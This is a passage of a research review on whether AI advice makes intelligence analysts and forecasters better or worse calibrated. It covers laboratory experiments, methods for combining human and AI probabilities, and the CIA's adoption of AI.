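IARPA could also have tested calibration directly. It could have used the 25 years of news to ask people about past events, hidden everything published afterwards, and recorded each person's probability before and after they saw the comments. With safeguards against leaked answers, which any backtest needs, this could have shown whether the comments moved people towards the truth and whether their probabilities became too extreme.

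### REASON's results so far

IARPA took proposals for REASON until May 2023 and planned two consecutive phases of 24 and 18 months. If work began in the second half of 2023, it should finish in about the first half of 2027. As of early December 2026, IARPA seems to have announced no contracts, results or cancellation. In April, IARPA (2026) announced five new AI programmes for extracting information from sources such as satellite images, circuit designs and online videos, but did not mention REASON.

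REASON's later tests were to include classified data, and the public may never see those results in full. Even developers with security clearance would get only an unclassified summary.

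## Does AI help make people more confident than they should be?

The trials described so far give little information about confidence. The executives who consulted ChatGPT gave more precise forecasts, a crude sign of confidence, and the German soldiers' confidence ratings did not clearly change. Psychologists and economists have compared confidence with performance more directly, on tasks such as logic problems, event planning and guessing ages from photographs. Most of these tasks resemble analysts' work less than forecasting does.

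People who used AI were overconfident in several of these experiments, but people without it often were too. To find out whether AI makes people overconfident, researchers have to measure how it changes both their confidence and their accuracy.

### Handing over memory and judgement

The clearest evidence that AI support harms calibration comes from a University of Surrey study, *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026). Participants solved diagnostic problems with different amounts of support for memory and for judgement. Psychologists call handing over part of a mental task in this way cognitive offloading. People who worked unaided had confidence that most closely matched their accuracy. Those who handed over only the judgement became overconfident, and those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident.

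Diagnosis resembles analysis more than most laboratory tasks do, because both involve choosing between explanations that fit the evidence more or less well. If the result carries over to analysts, a tool that only recommends a conclusion could push their confidence in the opposite direction from one that also tracks the evidence. An agency could not then predict whether its analysts would be overconfident or underconfident just from knowing that they use AI.

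Judgements can improve even when calibration gets worse. Suppose someone working alone is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. With an aid, they are right 80% of the time but always state 70%. They have gone from perfectly calibrated to ten points underconfident, but their Brier score has improved from 0.24 to 0.17. This kind of underconfidence would waste some of the aid's value, but it wouldn't make the analyst less useful than before.

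### Higher scores and the same overestimate

The best-known finding on AI and overconfidence comes from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In the first study, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test and had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5.

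That study had no unaided group, so the researchers compared its results with those of 3,543 people who had taken the same test earlier. By their statistical model, people's tendency to overestimate their scores was about twice as strong with AI. In the second study, which included an unaided group and offered everyone a small bonus for estimating their score accurately, the difference disappeared.

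| Second study | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 207 | 245 |
| Average score out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Average estimate of own score | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 78 | 86 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 73 | 83 |

AI users overestimated their scores by practically the same amount as people working without AI. In *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, Dolan (2025) reported the research for the news site PsyPost as evidence that AI can distort people's view of their own performance, but did not mention how much the unaided group had overestimated. The second study, which gives a better comparison than the first, does not support the idea that AI made people more overconfident on average.

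The confidence ratings for individual answers are even more favourable to AI. Weighting the table's figures by how often each group was right gives an average confidence of about 75% without AI and 85% with it, while accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, overconfidence fell from about 27 percentage points to 18. This calculation is rough, because the slider ran from "unsure" to "certain" and some people may not have meant 75 as a 75% chance.

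Wrong answers are still a concern because AI users were about ten points more confident in their mistakes than unaided people were in theirs, although AI users made fewer of them. Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups (area under the curve of 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without). A manager who double-checked only the answers people felt unsure about would have missed many errors in either group.

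These problems test whether a conclusion follows from a short passage, which is part of an analyst's work. But each has one right answer, all the necessary information is on the page, and people could paste the whole problem into the chatbot, as most did. About three quarters of the first study's 11,944 messages largely copied the questions.

### Fuller plans with the same gaps

Writing a plan with a chatbot's help is closer to drafting an assessment. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. They randomly assigned about half of the participants to see advice from GPT-4 on two of the events. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each piece of advice.

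The plans written with AI covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for the plans written without it. But they included only 18% of the steps that the researchers had removed from the AI's advice, compared with 25% for the plans written without AI. The advice apparently helped people cover more steps overall but made them less likely to think of the ones it left out. Similarly, an analyst who starts from an AI summary could write a more complete report that misses the same facts as the summary.

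Colombatto and colleagues' conclusion that AI advice increases people's confidence in themselves is broader than their results support. After planning an event, people who had seen the advice were on average no more confident in their own planning than people who had not (p = 0.999), once the researchers adjusted for their confidence beforehand. The advice did weaken the link between people's confidence before and after the task, which would happen if it made some doubtful people more confident and some confident people less so. Seeing the advice also had no effect on people's self-confidence when they later planned an event without it.

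Confidence in the AI rose even though its advice had gaps. People who were more confident in themselves also tended to write more complete plans, and the advice did not clearly change that relationship. Confidence was rated from 1 to 7, but the ratings did not correspond to specific levels of completeness, so the experiment could not determine whether anyone was overconfident.

### Who gains from AI advice

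People's initial confidence affects how much they gain from AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. For half the photographs, 493 of them also saw an AI system's estimate. The researchers told them that the system was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. It was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

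Without AI, nearly 80% of people were overconfident, and average confidence was 10.6 percentage points higher than accuracy, which is how often people were on the correct side of 50%. Seeing the AI's probability raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from about 65%. Yet 68% of those with the AI did worse than if they had always copied it.

Caplin and colleagues measured each person's ability and calibration on photographs without AI, then estimated how both were related to the gain from it. Their main model amounts to:

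gain in accuracy ≈ 6.2 − 2.2*a* + 1.4*c*

Here *a* is ability and *c* is calibration, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The table shows the result for people one standard deviation above or below average on each.

| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most. Overconfident people lost out mainly by overriding the AI on photographs where it was right, and less confident people mainly by following it where it was wrong. Friedman's officials might therefore ignore good advice, while analysts like the underconfident Canadians might give up sound judgements too easily.

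The researchers randomly assigned the AI but not people's calibration, so something else about well-calibrated people could explain their larger gains. The result held when the researchers also controlled for intelligence test scores. The task resembles analysis in that participants gave probabilities and got no feedback. But a photograph takes only a few seconds to judge, and participants knew that exactly half the people pictured were over 21, whereas analysts rarely have such a clear base rate.

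### Automation bias in a military task

Overconfidence in a machine can do as much harm as overconfidence in oneself. People show automation bias when they accept a machine's output despite having information that should have led them to reject it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

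The probability of switching after AI advice varied with people's background in AI, a combined measure of their knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while people who know more understand its limits. The differences are modest, and the drop at the top of the scale is less certain than it looks on the curve, because few people scored that high.

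Switching may have been reasonable. In the practice rounds, people were right only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing should probably follow an extensively tested system that disagrees with them. The researchers randomly chose whether each recommendation was right, so it contradicted the first answer about half the time. Someone who always followed the advice would have switched in about half the rounds, but people switched in only 23%. Many seem to have used the advice too little given what the researchers had told them, although any reliance on it was misplaced because it was really no better than chance.

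In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched 14% of the time and the public 23%. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description hardly affected how often the public switched.

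Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets trust AI more appropriately, perhaps because of their training. The response to testing supports that view. The lower rate of switching is weaker evidence, because the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right during practice, compared with 52% for the public, and people who are usually right have less reason to change their answers. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the public, so they may have had more experience of AI for reasons unrelated to West Point.

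Identifying aircraft in a few seconds is similar to some work with images or air-defence systems, but not much like writing an assessment over several days. Neither experiment measured calibration, because participants did not state probabilities.

### Why AI might make people too confident

**Fluent and detailed answers.** A long, well-written answer may seem more reliable than it is. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggested that the executives in their study were impressed by the detail and authority of ChatGPT's answers, and had no sceptical colleagues to talk to. According to Dolan, the logic-test researchers considered whether a fluent, instant explanation can make people think they understand something better than they do. In the planning experiment, confidence in the AI rose even though its advice was incomplete, which is consistent with this explanation. But none of these experiments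 compared answers that differed in fluency, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

AI may make people overconfident by making work feel easier, because people take difficulty as a sign that they may be wrong. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent answers weaken that sign, so people accept answers they should check, especially if they are novices. Yu (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, found that people felt they put in less effort with AI, even though they took just as long. In the second study of the logic test, the AI group took longer than the unaided group, at about 52 minutes compared with about 25. There is good evidence that AI makes work feel easier, but less evidence that this feeling makes people overconfident.

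People can mistake a model's knowledge for their own and lose track of how much outside help contributed to their success. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments with 2,440 people on several kinds of mental task. People judged their own performance more accurately when help arrived after a delay or when they had to choose to receive it. Automatic, immediate help may therefore be the hardest to distinguish from one's own thinking.

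The logic test provides some evidence against this explanation for chatbots. Both before and after the first study's test, people estimated that they would get 11.6 problems right without AI, so working with ChatGPT had not raised their opinion of their own ability. But they thought ChatGPT alone would have scored about 17.7, when its real average was 13.7. Much of their overconfidence may therefore have come from overrating ChatGPT rather than themselves.

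**Counting the model's agreement as independent confirmation.** Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that a report is genuine and asks a model that is right 80% of the time on such questions. If the model reaches its view independently and agrees, Bayes' rule gives:

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

Now suppose the analyst mentions their own view first, and half the time the model simply repeats it. It will then agree 90% of the time when the analyst is right and 60% of the time when the analyst is wrong. Agreement justifies a rise to only about 78%:

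(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.78

If the model always repeats the analyst's view, its agreement is not evidence and the probability should stay at 70%. An analyst who moves to 90% in every case will often be overconfident. Asking several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since they may make the same mistakes.

No experiment seems to have directly tested whether people make this error, but research on models suggests that asking a model to check its own answer is a poor way to test it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were better calibrated when researchers presented an answer as the user's rather than the model's own. An analyst who asks "Are you sure?" may therefore get more reassurance than is warranted. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but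 only 79% of their answers were right, and their overconfidence grew as questions became harder. The forecasting systems described earlier were more often underconfident, so the direction of a model's error depends on the task and the system.

### Evidence against a general rise in overconfidence

People often use AI advice too little, which conflicts with the idea that they generally trust it too much. Most of the people judging photographs would have done better to copy the AI, as would the Auckland students who consulted GPT-4. Caplin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and others in which the AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, but access to it did not improve the radiologists' performance. They used the AI's predictions but combined them incorrectly with their own.

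AI users do not always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, every group underestimated its score on a six-question test. On average, people without AI got 0.93 more questions right than they had predicted, and people with ordinary AI help got 0.53 more. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves depends partly on the questions, so a single test is not enough to judge AI's effect.

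AI help can improve calibration. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 159 people to predict strangers' incomes. All first practised without AI and received feedback on their confidence. One group then worked alone, while another gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and could revise. The group with AI was more accurate and better calibrated than the group without it.

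The improvement came mostly from people moving towards the AI's answer and level of confidence. Copying the AI works well when it is accurate and well calibrated, as the researchers had ensured here, but would otherwise pass on its errors. But in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants who repeatedly saw whether an AI had been right learned to correct for confidence that was too high, too low or even reversed. Analysts whose questions take months to resolve get far fewer chances to learn this.

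### When more confidence is justified

An analyst with better information should usually be more confident. Since overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of judgements that are right:

change in overconfidence = rise in confidence − rise in accuracy

AI help increases overconfidence only if it raises confidence more than accuracy. On the logic test, it did not do so by either measure. People's estimates of their scores rose by 3.5 points while their actual scores rose by 3.6, and their confidence in individual answers rose by about 10 percentage points while their accuracy rose by 18.

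How much an aid should change people's confidence also depends on how well calibrated they were without it. The Canadian analysts were about eight points underconfident, so if an aid raised their accuracy by two points, they could raise their confidence by ten and be well calibrated on average. Friedman's officials were overconfident, and 57% of their "90%" statements were true. Even if an aid raised that share to 67%, they would still need to lower their stated probability by 23 points.

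## How should AI advice be combined with an analyst's own probability?

An analyst who puts an event at 60% and then sees an AI forecast of 80% has to report one number. The agency can let the analyst revise after seeing the AI forecast, or collect the two forecasts separately and combine them by a formula. It can also let the AI answer some questions alone and assign analysts to the rest. Letting people revise is most common, but in the few direct comparisons it has done slightly worse than the alternatives.

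### Leaving the decision to the person

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

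The result depended heavily on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and others:

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
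| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the usual arrangement will become less attractive as AI forecasters improve.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read newer experiments, all of which used generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and the researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage. That comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because it uses the higher of two measured scores, which luck may have raised. Both analyses pool many kinds of performance, including accuracy and quality, so they are weak evidence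 about calibration.

### Revising compared with simple averaging

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) gave people's forecasts to language models, the reverse of the usual arrangement. GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now old, each made three forecasts on each of 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The models then received the human forecasters' median and could revise their forecasts. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

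| | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Plain average of first forecast and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The published paper, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, reports that seeing the human median improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, although the rounded scores imply about 32% for Claude 2. The models changed their forecasts more when the human median was further from their first forecast, which was sensible, but simply averaging the two was more accurate than the models' revised forecasts. The evidence is weaker than the p-values of 0.011 and 0.001 imply, because the paper counted three runs on each question as separate forecasts. The comparison also doesn't show whether using the human median alone would have been more accurate still.

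People may revise differently from models, but Ming's pilot study suggests that they gain less from AI advice than they could. The average of two forecasts always has a Brier score at least as good as the average of their two scores. Averaging each unaided person's forecast (0.147) with a model's (0.055) should therefore have scored about 0.101 or lower, but people who used the models as they liked scored 0.136. This is a rough calculation from a small study, in which the groups did not all answer the same questions.

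### How the model gets counted twice

Averaging is safe only if the analyst's probability does not already take the model's into account. If the analyst's probability is 60% and the model's is 80%, the two can be averaged in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The analyst's odds are 1.5 to 1, or 0.405 in log-odds, and the model's are 4 to 1, or 1.386. The average is 0.896, which converts back to odds of 2.45 to 1, or a probability of about 71%.

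A plain average would have given 70%, so the choice of method hardly matters here, but it matters more when one of the probabilities is close to 0% or 100%. The plain average of 50% and 99% is 74.5%, while averaging their log-odds gives 91%. If a system gives 99% too often, averaging log-odds would therefore distort the combined estimate more than a plain average would.

If the analyst has already moved from 60% to 70% after seeing the model's 80% forecast, averaging the log-odds of 70% and 80% gives about 75%. The model's forecast then unintentionally gets about 73% of the weight instead of half.

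The error can be much larger in a team. Suppose five analysts all see the model's forecast and each says 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1. If the agency treats their evidence as independent, it might extremize by doubling their log-odds, which squares the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. But the analysts may agree mainly because they all read the same forecast. If such events happen 75% of the time, reporting 90% worsens the average Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225, all of it calibration error.

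The agency could avoid this if it had recorded the analysts' own probabilities beforehand. If each had put the event at 60%, on evidence separate enough to justify the doubling, their combined odds would be 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which is 69%. Averaging that once with the model's 80% gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are only one option. A more general formula for combining probabilities is:

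combined forecast = analyst + *w* × (AI − analyst)

With *w* at 0.5, this is a plain average. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the weight that gives the best Brier score:

*w* = average of (AI − analyst) × (outcome − analyst) / average of (AI − analyst)²

The numerator is positive if the AI's probability tends to differ from the analyst's in the direction of the truth. Suppose the numerator averages 0.01 and the denominator averages 0.04, so the two probabilities typically differ by 20 percentage points. The best weight on the AI's probability is then 0.25, which improves the Brier score by 0.01² / 0.04, or 0.0025. An AI that is less accurate than the analyst can therefore still help, as long as the differences between them are informative.

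Tiwari and colleagues tested combining language models' forecasts with existing ones on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of their four language models, which could not search for news, had a Brier score about 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Adding the models' forecasts still improved the existing ones by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). When a model saw the existing forecast before making its own, the possible gain from combining the two fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. This is good evidence for making forecasts separately before combining them, though the study tested this with models rather than people. The models also made their forecasts after the outcomes were known, so some answers could have leaked to them.

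Combining an AI forecast with another forecast does not always improve accuracy. Alur and colleagues looked for the best mix of the AIA Forecaster and market prices. On actively traded markets, where the price was more accurate than the AI, the best mix still gave the AI about a third of the weight and scored 0.106 (lower is better), better than either alone. On ForecastBench's market questions, where the AI was much more accurate than the price, the mix scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone at 0.075.

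A less accurate forecaster can reduce the accuracy of a combined forecast more when the weights are equal. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and models ranked 30 Kickstarter projects by how much money they expected each to raise. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best of three investors. Combining those two rankings gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's alone.

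Agencies need past results to decide how much weight to give the AI's probability and the analyst's, and they may not have enough. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) warns that weights learned from a short history can be unstable, and treats equal weights as the natural benchmark. Tiwari and colleagues did not change the existing forecast until at least 150 questions had resolved. They estimated one set of weights for all sources, then moved towards separate weights for each source as its results accumulated. An agency could likewise start with shared weights for all its analysts and move towards individual ones, since few analysts will soon have 150 resolved questions.

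### Letting the AI answer some questions alone

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied when to automate a judgement and when to assist a person. They paid about 3,500 people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. The researchers had recalibrated the AI's probabilities.

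In the first stage, everyone saw the AI's probability. When it was between 33% and 69%, people were more accurate than they would have been by following it. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow it. The second stage compared several arrangements:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, shown the AI's probability | 72.3% |
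| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise shown its probability | 74.9% |
| Formula combining people's probabilities with the AI's | 75.3% |

The researchers calculated the last row afterwards. Automating the confident cases did nearly as well as the formula in that row, mainly because it stopped people from overruling the AI when it was probably right. On the remaining statements, showing people the AI's probability made no clear difference.

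People underreacted to the AI mostly because they trusted their own information too much. When they were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting any distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1 points.

Seeing the AI's probability also reduced people's effort by about 10%. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability that it was true was near 100% than when it was near 50%. The reduced effort only slightly lowered the quality of their own information.

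Analysts may instead behave like the radiologists in Agarwal's earlier study, who gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own judgement. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If this is true of analysts, warning them about overconfidence would not make them use the AI better.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated how the results would change with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of labour would have people decide 14% of the statements, compared with 46% for GPT-4o, and would reach 86.7% accuracy. The researchers assumed that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

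Selective automation needs an AI whose probabilities are reliable on the questions it is given. The researchers could ensure that because they had about 42,000 statements with known answers. They scored only whether each answer was right, so a correct 51% judgement counted the same as a correct 99% one. An agency that publishes probabilities would also need to check the AI's calibration, particularly on the confident forecasts that no analyst would review.

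Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a way to keep a person involved in every decision. A person and an AI system decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose that each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first person and the AI are both right 56% of the time and disagree 38% of the time, so the accuracy is:

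0.56 + 0.38 × 0.7 ≈ 0.83

That is better than both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people, which would be right 78% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, however, the method would do worse than the AI alone, at about 87%.

On six existing datasets, two of them about geopolitical forecasting, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. It is less useful when people and the AI make the same mistakes, because nobody reviews the answer once they agree. It also produces only a yes or a no, so an agency would still need another way to estimate a probability.

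### What a confidence label does

Many AI systems display a confidence level with their answers, which might help people decide when to defer. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested this on 184 people with 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

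Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the advice when its confidence label was what the researchers called calibrated, but by only 2 points when the label was miscalibrated. People tended to accept wrong answers given with high confidence and to reject right answers given with low confidence. They also rated confident advice as more useful (2.48 out of 4) than unconfident advice (1.87).

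But Fregosi and colleagues used "calibrated" in an unusual sense. They called a single answer calibrated if the AI was either right and confident or wrong and unsure. A system that was perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense would still get one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, and those would have counted as miscalibrated here. The 20-point gain therefore comes from cases where the AI's confidence matched whether it was right, and no real system can offer only those cases. The experiment is better evidence that people follow confidence labels whether or not the labels are accurate. This may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying an AI's confidence, since labels that help in some cases will mislead in others.

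### Rules an agency could adopt now

Analysts could write down their own probability before they see the AI's. None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to do this or not, so the case for it rests on the double-counting arithmetic and on the test of language models by Tiwari and colleagues. It might backfire if analysts revise their own estimates, because someone who has committed to 60% may be reluctant to move. That reluctance matters less if a formula combines the two probabilities.

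More evidence supports showing analysts the AI's track record, but it is mostly indirect. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants whether answers were right. With this feedback, humans and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations, and without it they fell short by 0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not be the cause. Most analysts would also get a page of past scores rather than feedback after every answer. The West Point cadets did respond to a one-line description of how thoroughly an AI had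 been tested, so even a summary may have some effect.

An agency doesn't need experimental evidence to justify recording the analyst's first probability, the AI's probability and the analyst's final one. Without the first two, it can't estimate weights for combining them or find out whether its analysts' revisions help. Once enough questions have resolved, it can compare the Brier scores of all three with that of the plain average of the first two. If the average keeps scoring better than the final probability, the agency should combine the two forecasts by formula instead of leaving that to the analyst.

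## Do these findings carry over to secret, high-stakes analysis?

American intelligence agencies are already building AI into analysts' daily work, but none seems to have published results on how it affects the accuracy or calibration of their judgements. For now, any estimate of the effect has to start from trials that used forecasting questions and laboratory tasks, and then account for how secret analysis differs. Some differences give analysts an advantage that trial participants lacked, while others make mistakes more likely or harder to find.

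### AI at the CIA

In April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement, but Defense One's account of Ellis's speech, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, does not include that detail. Neither article gives the report's subject or indicates how accurate it was.

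Ellis also said that within two years the CIA would build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms. They would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with official standards, but he said they would not do the analysts' thinking. Drafting key judgements is close to doing that thinking, though, because they are a report's main conclusions and often include its most important probabilities. If the software writes "very likely" in its draft, the analyst sees a machine's estimate before making their own.

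The agency has moved quickly since then. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) reports that Director John Ratcliffe restructured its technology and acquisition offices in the summer. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports him saying that the CIA could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) are making changes too. One existing CIA tool, OSIRIS, uses language models to summarise large amounts of public information and lets analysts question it through a chatbot (The Cipher Brief, *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*).

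"Course correcting" requires a way to tell that the course is wrong. According to a National Academies publication, Barbara Mellers warned that the agencies will not be able to judge whether new analytic tools are useful unless they measure accuracy numerically.

### Secret sources

A public language model has no access to an agency's secret files, either through its training data or through web search. Its forecasts should therefore be less accurate relative to an analyst's than they were in the public contests, and analysts should have more reason to overrule it.

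Suppose a model that reads only public sources puts the chance of a coup at 10%. An analyst agrees, then sees an intercepted message that is six times as likely to exist if officers are planning a coup as if they are not. The odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, so the analyst should say 40%. Averaging that with the model's 10% gives 25%. If events like this happen 40% of the time, forecasting 25% instead of 40% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225. This analyst would lose accuracy by moving back toward the model's forecast, whereas people in the trials usually lost accuracy by ignoring the model.

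Combining forecasts is also more valuable when they draw on separate information, as long as the agency gives the better-informed forecast enough weight. The pooled experiments on human–AI teams are consistent with this, because the combination tended to beat both the people alone and the AI alone when the people were better than the AI. It is uncertain how often secrets give analysts such an advantage. When the Good Judgment Project's volunteers used a prediction market, they did about as well as the intelligence agencies' market, even though they had no access to secrets.

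Agencies can also run models on their own networks and let them search classified reports. This reduces the model's disadvantage and makes the trial with German soldiers more relevant, since its tool also searched a fixed set of documents. But a system calibrated on public news may not stay calibrated on intercepts and agents' reports, so the agency would have to test it again on its own material.

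### False information planted by an adversary

Intelligence analysts often have opponents who want them to be wrong, while forecasters in trials seldom do. Such opponents should make both people and AI systems less accurate and more overconfident than the trials suggest.

Suppose an analyst gives a hypothesis a 50% chance. If it is true, there is a 40% chance that a certain kind of report will arrive, and if it is false, there is a 10% chance that one will arrive through an honest mistake. When the report arrives, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Now suppose that when the hypothesis is false, there is also a 30% chance that an adversary plants such a report. The chance of seeing at least one if the hypothesis is false becomes 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37%. The report now justifies a probability of only:

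0.4 / (0.4 + 0.37) ≈ 52%

A forecaster who had learned from questions without deception how much to trust reports would still say 80%. Running the model ten times and averaging the answers would not help if the same planted story turned up in every run, and the agreement between runs might look like confirmation. A summary could make things worse by leaving out which source each claim came from.

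AI could also help here, because software can compare thousands of reports for shared phrasing or a common origin, which a person with a deadline may not have time to do. None of the trials described earlier tested this. The German trial came closest, because its articles included rival governments' accounts of the gas attack, but nobody had written them to deceive the search tool.

### Rare events

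Analysts often have to warn of rare events, such as a nuclear test or the sudden fall of a government. Base rates are uncertain because there are few past cases, and an agency may need decades to learn whether its small probabilities are right.

The difference between a 2% and a 5% chance of an attack can change a decision. If an attack would cost $100 million and preventing it would cost $3 million, prevention is worthwhile at 5% but not at 2%. Yet an analyst who says 2% when the true frequency is 5% adds only 0.03², or 0.0009, to the average Brier score.

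The table shows how many 2% forecasts an agency would need to detect this error by counting events. It assumes the events are independent and the agency raises an alarm when the count reaches the number in the fourth column.

| Forecasts at 2% | Events expected if 2% is right | Events expected if 5% is right | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
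| 100 | 2 | 5 | 5 or more | 5% | 56% |
| 200 | 4 | 10 | 8 or more | 5% | 79% |
| 400 | 8 | 20 | 14 or more | 3% | 94% |

With about 200 forecasts, the agency therefore has roughly a four-in-five chance of noticing. The Canadian unit that Mandel and Barnes studied made 1,514 forecasts of every kind in almost seven years, so one analyst may well not make 200 forecasts at 2% in a whole career. The agency could pool forecasts from many analysts, but one group's overconfidence might then hide another's underconfidence. The agency would need more forecasts if the events were related, such as coups in neighbouring countries.

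The trials' results should therefore count for less on rare events, though this doesn't clearly favour either the analyst or the AI system. Researchers can have an AI system answer hundreds of low-probability questions in a day, which would test its calibration on rare public events much faster than anyone could test an analyst's. This would not establish how well the system judges a secret weapons programme.

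### Questions that may never have an answer

Many intelligence questions concern the present or someone's motives, and their answers may never be known. A government may never admit why it moved its troops, and a suspected laboratory may burn down before anyone inspects it. That makes calibration harder to improve because the best-supported remedies, such as recalibration, weighting by past accuracy and feedback, all require knowing the outcomes.

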